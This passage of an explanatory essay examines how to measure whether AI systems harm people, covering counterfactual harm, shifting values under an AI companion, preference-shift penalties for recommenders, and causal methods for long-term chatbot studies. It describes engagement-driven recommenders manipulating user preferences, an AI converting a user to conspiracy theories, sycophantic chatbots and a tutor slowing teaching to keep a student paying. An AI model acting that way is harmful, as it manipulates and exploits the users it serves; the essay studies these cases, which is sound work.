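People can also disagree about the default level. Suppose a hospital's AI is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumor, and he dies. His family compares his death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the AI was the best policy, and that only outcomes possible under that policy should count.

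### Counting benefit and harm separately

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action rather than a default level. Let U be how well off the person is. Then, in simplified notation,

harm = expected value of max{0, U(default) − U(actual)}, given what we observed

benefit = expected value of max{0, U(actual) − U(default)}, given what we observed.

Taking the larger of zero and the difference means only losses count toward harm and only gains toward benefit. Nobody knows what the default would have led to, so both are expected values, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the student who scored 66 with a tutor had an even chance of scoring 70 or 60 without it. The expected harm is 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, and the expected benefit is 0.5 × 6 = 3 points.

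Richens and colleagues prove that the two always add up in the following way:

average outcome with the action − average outcome with the default = expected benefit − expected harm.

The student's average outcome without the tutor is 65, so the net effect is 66 − 65 = 1, which equals the average benefit of 3 minus the average harm of 2. The net effect always equals the average benefit minus the average harm, because any difference between two outcomes equals its gain, if any, minus its loss, if any, and this remains true when we average over all the possibilities. So an average effect of +1 could come from a benefit of 1 and no harm, or from a benefit of 30 and a harm of 29.

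Their main example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so its recovery rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 also has a recovery rate of 80%, because it cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20%, who have an unforeseeable allergy to it. The model assumes that the allergy is equally common among those who would have recovered untreated and those who would have died.

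| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have recovered anyway, and do | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died, but recover (benefit) | 30 | 40 |
| Would have recovered, but die (harm) | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died anyway, and do | 20 | 10 |

If recovery counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and an expected harm of 0, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The net effect is 0.3 in both cases. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors systematically favor treatment 1, which never kills a patient who would have lived without it.

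Two hypothetical AI tutors help students in a course where half would pass the exam on their own. One gives hints, which get 60% of students through the exam and make no difference to the rest, half of whom pass anyway. The other gives full solutions, which get 80% of students through, but the remaining 20% rely on them so heavily that they fail. Both tutors have a pass rate of 80%, but every student who fails with the hint tutor would have failed anyway, while half of those who fail with the solution tutor would have passed without it.

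### Why a trial's average can't tell the two tutors apart

A trial that randomly assigned students to the hint tutor, the solution tutor or no tutor would find pass rates of 80%, 80% and 50%. It would correctly show that both tutors raise the pass rate by 30 percentage points. But because of the problem Holland described, it couldn't show which of the failing students would have passed without a tutor. Richens and colleagues get the information required for the table by assuming a causal model of how each treatment works.

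Without such a model, a trial can still set an upper limit on the share of students a tutor harms. The share who would pass alone but fail with the tutor can't exceed the share who would pass alone or the share who fail with the tutor. Here those shares are 50% and 20%, so each tutor harms at most 20% of students. The true figures are 0% for the tutor that gives hints and 10% for the one that gives solutions, and both are consistent with the trial's pass rates.

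Knowing more about the students narrows the range. *What's the Harm?* (2022) shows how to calculate the tightest possible limits on the share of people a treatment harms, using everything researchers recorded about them beforehand. Suppose a pretest perfectly identifies the students who would pass without a tutor. All of these students pass with the hint tutor, but only 80% pass with the solution tutor. The solution tutor must then have harmed the other 20% of them, or 10% of the whole course. Real pretests are much less accurate, so they would usually leave a range.

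Someone choosing between treatments may want to give harm extra weight. Richens and colleagues do this by subtracting λ × harm from the person's well-being, where λ is how averse we are to causing harm. With any positive λ, the hint tutor scores higher. They also applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model fitted to data from randomized trials. A dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and lost only 2% of the improvement in symptoms. The harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would have fared without the drug, which no trial measures.

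### How to choose the default action

In Richens and colleagues' version of the golf clubs case, Alice has no obligation to give Bob any clubs, so the default is that she keeps them, and doing so doesn't harm him. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, she owes him the clubs. The default is then that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him, even though he ends up without clubs in both cases.

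Suppose clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but the doctor does nothing and the patient dies. The doctor's default is treatment 1, which in Richens and colleagues' model would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated, so the expected harm to this patient is 0.6. For a passing stranger with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so the harm from doing nothing is zero. Richens and colleagues add that the stranger's failure to help may still be morally reprehensible.

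As an objection, Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines but whose patient has a rare, terrible reaction to the medicine. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the measured harm is zero, even though the medicine plainly hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default needn't be what the agent ought to do. We should compare the medicine with no medicine to find out whether it hurt the patient, and compare the doctor's neglect with proper care to find out whether the neglect did. Neither group offers a general method for choosing a default.

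Influence that builds up over a year is also harder to judge because the default could be a single action or a whole course of action. Richens and colleagues sketch an extension to repeated decisions that compares the AI's action at each step with the default from whatever state the person has already reached. This could miss gradual harm. A student who has come to depend on her AI tutor may do worse on any given day in May without it, so by this comparison the tutor benefits her every day that month. Yet she might be doing better now if she had never started using it. Detecting that loss requires using a year without the tutor as the default.

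### An AI that helps less than it could have

Suppose a student would score 70 alone, scores 74 with an AI tutor, and would have scored 80 with a better version that the company could have supplied. She does 4 points better than she would have with no tutor, but 6 points worse than she would have with the better version. Whether that 6-point shortfall is a harm or a missed benefit depends on other facts about the case.

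If the company never promised anything better, it has benefited her less than it might have. If her school paid for the better version and the company supplied the cheaper one, the case is like the prepaid golf clubs, and the company harmed her by 6 points even though she is better off than with no tutor. If she was already using the better version and the company quietly replaced it to save money, Klocksiem's test also points to harm, because she was going to get the better outcome until the company intervened.

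A tutor that teaches slowly so that a student keeps paying is harder to judge. The student still scores 4 points higher than she would with no tutor. By Feinberg's revised test, the company harmed her if it had a duty to put her learning first, as we would expect of a human tutor. People who think a software company owes its customers only what it advertises will disagree that it had this duty, and measuring her scores can't settle the disagreement.

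Requiring the best possible tool for each student doesn't help either. If students' responses to the two tutors are independent, as in the medical model, 16 of the 20 students who fail with the hint tutor would have succeeded with the solution tutor, and vice versa. Each tutor then "harms" 16% of students compared with the other, including some who would have done no better alone. Richens and colleagues make a similar criticism of a later definition by Beckers and colleagues that compares each outcome with the best alternative. They note that when a patient would have done better on another treatment, people in medicine normally call the treatment given less effective, and call it harmful only if it does worse than no treatment.

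The same judgment is needed for the sycophantic chatbot that left users 0.19 points less satisfied with their social interactions than a neutral one did. Anyone who calls that gap a harm has to argue that the company owed its users the neutral design, or at least one that didn't flatter them.

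## What if the AI changed the values by which the person judges it?

To decide whether an AI harmed someone, we have to compare how well off she is in her actual life and in a counterfactual one, which assumes that one scale can measure both. But years of using an AI can change what a person wants, so the scale may differ between the two lives.

Nina, an invented teenager, plays in a band at 14 and spends most weekends with friends. She starts talking to an AI companion about her songs, and after two years she prefers to write music alone. Without the companion, she would still have been in the band at 16 and would have hated being alone so much. Suppose three versions of Nina could rate both lives out of 100.

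| Who is judging | Life with the companion | Life without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina at 14 | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| Nina at 16, with the companion | 90 | 45 | +45 |
| Nina at 16, if she had never met it | 35 | 80 | −45 |

Each 16-year-old prefers her own life. Researchers could estimate average ratings like these in a randomized trial by asking teenagers to rate both ways of living, but they would still have to decide which row to use.

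Another option is to let each 16-year-old rate only the life she leads, which gives 90 − 80 = +10. Trials do this whenever they compare how satisfied two groups are. But an AI can raise satisfaction by improving people's lives or by making people easier to satisfy, and the scores look the same either way.

### Whose values should count?

Nina at 14 may not understand what she is judging, even though she seems a good judge because the companion hadn't influenced her yet. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it and also changes their core preferences. Her main example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that this can also happen gradually. No single coffee or dinner with a new acquaintance transforms anyone, but after decades together people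 may find they could never have imagined the bond they now have. Two years of nightly conversations with a companion might change Nina in the same way.

Some philosophers reply that people can learn a lot from similar experiences, and Nina has presumably spent a few weekends writing songs alone. Even so, giving her younger self a veto would rule out much ordinary growth. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, observes that he doesn't currently endorse the preferences he would have if he adopted a child. If people's values were their own only when their earlier selves approved of them, the values of many devoted parents would not count as their own.

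Nina at 16 knows the life she is judging, but the companion may have produced her approval. Pettigrew imagines someone who is firmly against adopting a child until the government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that when he learns about the methods, he is glad the government used them. His approval doesn't make the methods acceptable, even though it satisfies the "as judged by themselves" test, under which it is fine to nudge people toward a choice if they are happy about it afterward. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test may have no single answer for transformative choices, since people might be happy either way.

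People form adaptive preferences by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have raised a similar worry that people who have had to live in poverty may say they are satisfied. If Nina's friends stopped inviting her out and she then decided that she had never liked parties, her low rating of a sociable life is weak evidence that the companion did her good. The rating deserves more weight if she turned down invitations because she had discovered that she loved composing. One way to check is to see whether her interest returns when the invitations do. Adapting can also be sensible, as when a pianist injures a hand and comes to love teaching.

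We could instead ask the Nina who never met the companion. Her values fit the no-AI baseline because the companion had no part in forming them, though her bandmates, her school and her other apps still influenced them, as such things do for anyone. She may also be unable to judge the life with the companion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses parents deciding whether to give a deaf child a cochlear implant. If Paul is right, a person who grows up in a deaf community can't say what a hearing life would have been worth to her, and a person who grows up hearing can't say what life in a deaf community would have been worth. The difficulty is less symmetrical for Nina at 16, since the Nina with the companion at least remembers having a band.

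An outside standard of flourishing, such as a list of goods that includes friendship, health and achievement, doesn't rely on the judgment of any version of Nina. It lets us criticize an AI that has made her content with very little. But we would judge the companion to be bad for her if the list put friendship first, and might judge it to be good for her if the list put creative work first. People can also mistake an unfamiliar life for a bad one. Disability advocates argue that being deaf is a different way of living and not a worse one, which hearing people could easily miss when drawing up a list.

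Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes a compromise. He argues that a person's present self should decide by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Each life is rated only by the selves who would exist in it. With equal weights, Nina's life with the companion scores (40 + 90) / 2 = 65, and her life without it scores (80 + 80) / 2 = 80. Her life with the companion scores higher only if her 16-year-old self gets more than 80% of the weight.

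Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for instance by shared memories and values. Under this weighting, the more the companion changes Nina's values, the less her approval counts in its favor. However, Pettigrew designed the method for people making decisions about their own lives, not for judging somebody else's influence on them. Paul objects that it treats a person's future selves like other people. The method also assumes that a 90 from one Nina and an 80 from another are on the same scale, which is hard to establish.

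### Using random recommendations as the baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to estimate by computer what a person would have been like without the AI. It studies recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see. A system trained to keep users engaged over a long period has an incentive to change their preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. The method has four steps.

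1. Infer preferences from behavior. The researchers train a neural network on records of what a recommender offered and what each user picked. The network never sees anyone's preferences, so it learns to guess preferences that would explain the user's next choice. This requires an assumption about how people choose. Here it is that they are more likely to pick things they value more, with some randomness.
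2. Predict how preferences would shift under a different recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender offers some items, and the network simulates a choice. The researchers add that choice to the user's history and repeat the process. They also describe a way of working back to a user's initial preferences, to estimate how these would have developed if the user had had another recommender from the start.
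3. Define a "natural" shift. Ideally, this is how preferences would change if users could see and consider everything available. Since nobody can do that, the researchers use the shift that would occur under random recommendations.
4. Penalize departures from it. The researchers take the items a user chose and value them twice, using the preferences she has developed and the preferences she would have developed naturally. The difference, added up over time, is the size of the departure.

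Suppose Nina's companion suggests things to do, and she now values an evening of composing alone at 8. If random suggestions would have left her valuing it at 3, that evening adds 8 − 3 = 5 to the departure.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They trained one recommender only to maximize long-term engagement and another to choose items that users would value according to their current, initial and natural preferences, giving each set equal weight. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by each set of preferences.

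| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender drove users' preferences toward one spot, where they chose things they would originally have considered slightly worse than nothing. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The second recommender predictably did better on the last two rows, since the researchers trained it to. It's more encouraging that the penalty still worked when they trained the recommender on the neural network's imitation of the users. A company would have to do that, because it can't look up its customers' true preferences.

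These results show that the method can work in simulation, but they don't show that it would work on people. The simulated users all followed one model of preference change adapted from economics, and each record in the data covered only ten rounds of recommendations. The researchers deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation. They acknowledge that real preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, and that the "preferences" they model are momentary inclinations that don't capture what people want in the long term. This is a serious limitation in Nina's case, because her change took two years and involved her friendships.

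A random recommender isn't neutral either. Its picks depend on the catalog, so on a site full of angry videos it would mostly show angry videos. In the simulation, random recommendations also moved users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the engagement-only recommender. Random picks also differ from what people do without a recommender, which is to search, ask their friends or go outside.

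### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) object in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that the method ignores whether users welcome the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would benefit him, even if it moved him far from his natural path. The same objection applies to systems that serve people according to the preferences they would have had without the system.

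People also have preferences about how they change. Nina might be happy to grow more independent by trying things out, but object to a companion that did this by making her friends seem dull. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how its suggestions are likely to affect them and ask whether they are comfortable with that, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. This would require predictions about individuals far beyond anything the simulations tested.

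Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could get around this safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences too. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, but Pettigrew points out that the two often change together. He prefers being someone who wants a child-free life, and expects that if he adopted, he would prefer being someone who wants to be a parent. At 16, Nina may be glad to be someone who likes solitude, but it would be more informative to know what she wanted at 14. The change looks more like help if she wished then that she could enjoy her own company, and more like harm if she dreaded losing her friends. Researchers could easily ask such questions before a trial, though the answers would come from a 14-year-old who may not understand what she is accepting or refusing.

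### Why no choice of judge works everywhere

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what an AI would do if its designers told it to satisfy a particular version of the user. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first one, which counts as −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. An AI that maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it has at least three turns, since −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

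The researchers compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count and found problems with all of them. Several correspond to Nina's possible judges:

- The earlier self. A therapy chatbot that serves a patient's initial preferences may reinforce unhealthy habits of thought because he approved of them when he started.
- The later self. The AI has a free hand to change people, provided that they end up approving.
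- The self without the AI. This gives up on the AI helping people to develop better preferences than they would have had alone. It can also backfire. If a man's lifelong ambition is to be a poet, an AI serving that ambition may push him into a life he turns out to hate, and keep him there.
- An outside standard. Someone has to choose it.

The pattern of preferences isn't enough to decide the question either, because very different situations can produce the same ratings. Nina's ratings would also fit a girl whose bandmates spent their weekends shoplifting, and many people would then be pleased that she had come to prefer staying home.

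The most cautious of the eight options allows an AI to influence a person only if every version of that person considers the result at least as good as what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Nina's companion fails this test because two of the three Ninas prefer life without it. A companion that helped her write songs for the band might pass. Carroll and colleagues warn that in many situations the only policy that passes is to do nothing, which would rule out a lot of useful teaching and therapy.

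They also acknowledge that it can be hard to define "doing nothing" in practice. Two years without the AI is a very different default from one evening without it, both for Nina and for the student who came to depend on her AI tutor.

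## How can influence that builds up over months or years be estimated?

Suppose the student who came to depend on her AI tutor has used it for an hour a day since September, and that we could know her score on a test in May under five different histories.

| History | Score in May |
|---|---|
| An hour a day since September | 66 |
| No tutor at any time | 70 |
| An hour a day until April, then none | 58 |
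| Fifteen minutes a day since September | 71 |
| No tutor until January, then an hour a day | 73 |

Researchers call the exact quantity a study tries to estimate its estimand. The table contains four of them, each useful to someone different.

- Using versus never having used: 66 − 70 = −4. Her parents need this figure to judge whether the tutor has harmed her.
- Continuing versus stopping now: 66 − 58 = +8. She needs this one herself if she is thinking of giving it up before the test.
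- More versus less use: 66 − 71 = −5. This would help someone setting a daily limit.
- One pattern of use versus another: 66 − 73 = −7. A school could use it to decide when in the year to introduce the tutor.

Researchers can easily estimate one of these and report it as another. In deactivation experiments, researchers ask regular users to stop for a while, which lets them estimate the effect of stopping now. Here, such an experiment would measure the +8 but not the −4.

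### Effects that build up, fade or arrive late

Suppose each month with a chatbot adds 1 point to a person's loneliness, and a fraction r of whatever has already accumulated carries over into the next month. After n months the total is

1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), for r below 1.

If nothing carries over, the effect stays at 1 point however long the person uses the chatbot. If half carries over, it levels off at 2. If 90% carries over, it reaches 7.2 points after a year, and if everything does, it reaches 12. A one-month trial would find an effect of 1 point in all four cases, so researchers couldn't use it to distinguish a harmless habit from a serious one.

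Having people stop for a month doesn't reveal much of the built-up influence either. With 90% carryover, someone who quits after a year falls from 7.2 points to 6.5 a month later, while someone who carries on rises to 7.5. The difference is again 1 point, because most of the year's influence is still present in both people. The 7.2 points would take about six months without the chatbot to fade to 3.8. In the week-long companion experiment, the daily benefit didn't grow, which is what we would expect if little carried over, at least from one day to the next.

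Some effects also arrive late. A student who lets an AI tutor write her proofs may get good marks until the first exam she has to sit without it. The formula above omits such delays because it assumes each month's effect begins at once. Researchers have to follow people for longer than the delay to detect a delayed effect, and measure the outcome several times to see how the effect changes over time.

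### When adjusting for loneliness hides the effect

Long studies must also account for time-varying confounding, in which past use affects loneliness and loneliness affects later use. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, a coin flip decides who uses a chatbot in the first month. Afterward, 60% of users and 40% of non-users are lonely. In the second month people choose for themselves, and 80% of the lonely people and 20% of the others use the chatbot. Second-month use has no effect on anyone. Final distress is 15 points for people who were lonely after the first month and 10 for everyone else.

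| First month | After it | People | Use in month two | Don't use in month two | Final distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Lonely | 300 | 240 | 60 | 15 |
| Used | Not lonely | 200 | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| Didn't use | Lonely | 200 | 160 | 40 | 15 |
| Didn't use | Not lonely | 300 | 60 | 240 | 10 |

The true effect of always using the chatbot, compared with never using it, is 1 extra point of distress. First-month use raises the share of lonely people by 20 percentage points, and loneliness adds 5 points of distress, so the average increase is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point.

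A raw comparison gives a much larger estimate. The 280 people who used the chatbot in both months have an average distress of 14.3, and 240 of them were lonely. The 280 who never used it average 10.7, and only 40 of them were lonely. The difference is 3.6 points, mostly because lonely people were more likely to choose to use the chatbot.

Adjusting for loneliness, the usual remedy, means comparing lonely users with lonely non-users, and other users with other non-users. The adjusted difference is 0, because every lonely person scores 15 and everyone else scores 10. The chatbot caused distress by making people lonely, so comparing equally lonely people removes that effect along with the confounding. *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents* describes the same structure in research on teenage drinking, where alcohol may lead to cannabis use,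 which may then affect both later drinking and the brain.

Adjustment can also create a spurious association, as Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017) point out in *An Introduction to G Methods*. Suppose some people go through an unrecorded breakup that makes them lonely now and distressed later. Among lonely people, those who didn't use the chatbot in the first month are more likely to have had a breakup, since something other than the chatbot made them lonely. They will tend to be more distressed later, so first-month use will look protective.

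### Two ways to get the right answer

The epidemiologist James Robins developed the g-methods ("g" for "generalized") for this problem. One of them, the g-formula, estimates how the population would have turned out if everyone had followed the same pattern of use. In the example, it takes three steps.

1. Find how many people became lonely after each first month: 60% of users and 40% of non-users.
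2. Among people who followed the pattern of interest, find the average distress of the lonely and of the rest. Here these are 15 and 10 for both patterns.
3. Combine the averages from step 2 using the percentages from step 1.

If everyone always used the chatbot, average distress would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 = 13. If nobody ever did, it would be 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 10 = 12. The difference is 1, as it should be. The raw comparison went wrong by using the share of lonely people among those who happened to continue, which was 86%, instead of the 60% who became lonely after using the chatbot. In symbols, with a₀ and a₁ for use in the two months and l for loneliness,

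average Y(a₀, a₁) = Σ over l of [average Y given a₀, l and a₁] × [share with l given a₀].

The other technique, inverse-probability weighting, gives more weight to people who were less likely to use the chatbot as they did. A lonely person who used it in both months had a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of doing so, and gets a weight of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Someone who wasn't lonely had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance, and gets a weight of 10. Among people who used it in both months, the 240 lonely ones count as 600 and the 40 others as 400, for an average of 13. Among people who never used it, the 40 lonely ones count as 400 and the 240 others as 600, for an average of 12. The difference is again 1. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, call the weighted group a pseudopopulation, in which the measured risk factors no longer predict who gets the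 treatment.

In this example we could also have compared the two coin-flip groups, whose averages are 13 and 12. That works only because second-month use has no effect, which a researcher wouldn't know beforehand.

Most of the 4,096 possible patterns of monthly use over a year will have few followers or none. Researchers therefore often assume a simple relationship, such as

average distress = β₀ + β₁ × months of use.

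An equation like this, about what would happen if everyone followed a given pattern, is a marginal structural model. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) warns against confusing the model with weighting, which is one way of estimating it. However it is estimated, this model implies that using a chatbot from January to June has the same effect on distress in December as using it from July to December, which is wrong if effects fade.

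### What the methods assume

Naimi and colleagues list three assumptions behind all g-methods.

- Consistency: the outcome we see in people who followed a pattern is the outcome they would have had if someone had assigned them that pattern. This is doubtful if "using AI" covers both a flirtatious companion and a homework helper.
- Exchangeability: among people with the same recorded history, those who use the AI this month don't differ from those who don't in any way that matters for the outcome.
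- Positivity: at every point, people with each kind of history sometimes use the AI and sometimes don't. If every lonely person used it, nobody could say how lonely people do without it.

Exchangeability is usually the hardest assumption to believe, and the data can't confirm it. Measuring loneliness badly is enough to violate it. If a questionnaire wrongly classified one person in ten as lonely or not lonely, the g-formula in the example above would give about 2.4 instead of 1.

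Positivity can fail by degrees. If only 1% of contented people use a companion, each of those users gets a weight of about 100, and a few unusual people can determine the result. Robins and colleagues recommend "stabilized" weights, which divide the overall chance of a person's behavior by the chance given their history. These weights vary less, but they can't add information about kinds of people who are rare in the data.

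The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, studied 2,178 men with HIV, of whom 1,296 started zidovudine and 750 died. In the raw data, men on the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3. But doctors tended to prescribe the drug as a man's count of CD4 immune cells fell, and the drug in turn affected the count. Weighting the data to allow for this reduced the ratio to 0.7 (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0), so the drug appeared to save lives. Lonely people who turn to chatbots resemble the sick men who started the drug, but few studies of chatbots have anything comparable to the regular blood tests that showed how sick the men were.

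### Planning the study as a trial

Before analyzing records of people's behavior, researchers can write down the randomized trial they would have liked to run and then imitate it as closely as the records allow. This is called target trial emulation. For a companion app, the plan might be:

- Who is eligible: adults who have never used a companion app.
- What they do: start now and use the app at least three days a week for a year, or avoid all companion apps for a year.
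- When the clock starts: the day a person is eligible and begins one of the two courses.
- What is compared: average loneliness twelve months later.

A plan like this prevents some common mistakes. Suppose 100 people install a companion app, and 40 of them feel worse and delete it within a month. A study that recruits people who have used it for more than a month will miss those 40. Starting follow-up on the day of installation includes all 100.

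A person's early behavior often fits several possible courses of use. Someone who has used an AI companion for a month may go on to use it for two months or for a year. In one solution, called clone-censor-weight, researchers copy the person's record into every group it fits, drop each copy when the person departs from that group's course, and give more weight to the remaining copies that resemble the dropped ones.

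Good planning doesn't remove time-varying confounding. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data*, a systematic review, concludes that emulation has to be combined with g-methods to remove it. In the review, 28 of the studies that applied these designs (60%) used at least one method to control for this confounding, most often weighting.

Researchers with access to the software can instead run a micro-randomized trial, in which an app randomizes what the same person receives many times. Each evening, for example, it might be randomly determined whether a companion suggests calling a friend. With 200 users and 60 evenings, there are 12,000 randomizations, which is enough to detect quite small effects on whether people call someone that night. Researchers can also see whether the suggestion works less well in week eight than in week one, or works better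 for people who have been alone all day.

The design is much weaker for cumulative influence. Comparing 60 evenings of suggestions with 60 evenings of none would require people whose coin landed the same way every time, and the chance of 60 heads in a row is about one in a billion billion. Researchers would have to either assume a rule for how the effects of separate evenings combine or randomize people to whole months with or without the feature, as in an ordinary long trial.

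### Cross-lagged models

Most long-term research on AI companions uses repeated surveys without any randomization, and psychologists often analyze such surveys with a cross-lagged panel model. In its basic form, the model predicts each variable from the earlier values of both:

loneliness₂ = a × loneliness₁ + b × use₁

use₂ = c × use₁ + d × loneliness₁.

If b is positive, people who used a chatbot more at the first survey were lonelier at the second than their earlier loneliness would predict. If d is positive, lonelier people went on to use chatbots more. These patterns don't necessarily mean that chatbot use affects loneliness or that loneliness affects chatbot use.

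The methodologist Ellen Hamaker and colleagues objected that these coefficients mix differences between people with changes within a person. Suppose Ann is usually very lonely and talks to a chatbot for ten hours a week, while Ben is rarely lonely and talks to one for two. Each feels slightly less lonely than usual after a month of heavier use than usual. The chatbot may be helping both of them, yet b can still be positive. This is because a single loneliness score measures someone's usual level imperfectly, so heavy use is further evidence that a person is usually lonely, like Ann, and will be lonely at the next survey too. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that the between-person and within-person associations can even point in opposite directions.

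The random-intercept version of the model estimates each person's stable level and analyzes only departures from it. For example, it tests whether Ann is lonelier than usual after using the chatbot more than usual. This requires at least three surveys, and small samples with fewer than four surveys can give unstable results. The model also accounts only for differences between people that stay constant. If a three-month depression makes Ann both lonelier and keener on the chatbot, this can appear in the results as an effect of the chatbot. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* and *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* both warn that such changing causes can produce spurious findings.

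The model can also miss cumulative influence. If two years with a chatbot had already made Ann lonelier before the first survey, the model would treat that change as part of her stable level and exclude it from the estimated effect. It can be useful for studying what follows an unusually heavy month of use, but it may not show what the habit has done to her.

### Four surveys in a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a twelve-month study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, increased chatbot use predicted loneliness on a single question but not on a broader measure. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Each time, between 26% and 30%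 said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

On the single question, the link ran both ways, since people who felt more emotionally isolated also tended to use chatbots more four months later. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable. The single question may detect real changes that the broader measure misses, or it may reflect passing moods. The difference in results may also be due to chance.

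Each survey covered chatbot use and isolation over the same four months. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier within a week, most of the effect will appear in the same survey as the chatbot use, and nobody can tell which came first.

Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves, new relationships and new children, which rules out some rival explanations but not others, such as illness, depression or a friend gradually drifting away. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. To support a causal claim, researchers would have to choose the main outcome in advance, record those other changes often enough to know whether they came before the chatbot use, and use g-methods to compare, say, a year of weekly use with a year of none. They would also have to deal with missing answers, because only 979 people completed all four of Folk and Dunn's surveys.

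### Replika users before and after they joined a forum

Yuan and colleagues used Reddit posts to study people who had started using the companion app Replika. They identified active users from phrases such as "my Replika" and compared each person's posts in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. The three control groups were people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted in forums about voice assistants, and people from forums about films and cute animals who hadn't posted about AI assistants.

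The researchers estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, and compared people with similar probabilities. This matching left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,849 and 6,770 people in two of the control groups, with 5,657 in the voice-assistant group. Then they calculated

(Replika users after − Replika users before) − (controls after − controls before).

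This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without Replika. The researchers used software to estimate the share of each person's posts that showed signs of various problems. The table gives the extra change among Replika users, in percentage points.

| Signs of | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice-assistant forums | Compared with no AI forums |
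|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine differences are statistically significant, and it's reassuring that they point the same way with three different control groups. But the loneliness result comes mostly from a change in the control groups. On the paper's scale, lonely language fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in those groups and changed by only +0.03 among Replika users. Matching may explain this. To find film fans who sounded as lonely as Replika users, the researchers may have picked people who were having an unusually bad year, and such people would tend to recover. Replika users may be lonelier than film fans in ordinary years, so their loneliness would fall less.

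Joining during a crisis could produce a similar result. In the 18 interviews that accompanied the Reddit analysis, people often described turning to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Suppose a breakup two weeks before someone joins the forum raises their share of lonely posts from 1% to 10% for those two weeks. Their average for the year before joining rises only to about 1.35%, so matching on that average would mostly miss the crisis. The following year would then look worse even if they had never used Replika.

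The starting date is also uncertain, since people may use Replika for months before they post about it. Joining a forum changes what people write about, and a post praising Replika for easing loneliness might count as lonely language. In 2023 the company also abruptly removed erotic roleplay, which upset many users, so some of the distress may have come from losing the companion they knew.

The paper described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* says that it cannot establish "true causality", although the university calls the work one of the first "causal, long-term examinations" of AI companions. To establish causality, researchers would need company records of when people actually started using the companions, direct measures of well-being, and a record of what was happening in people's lives in the weeks before. They would also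 need to include users who never post on Reddit.

### A year of sustained companionship

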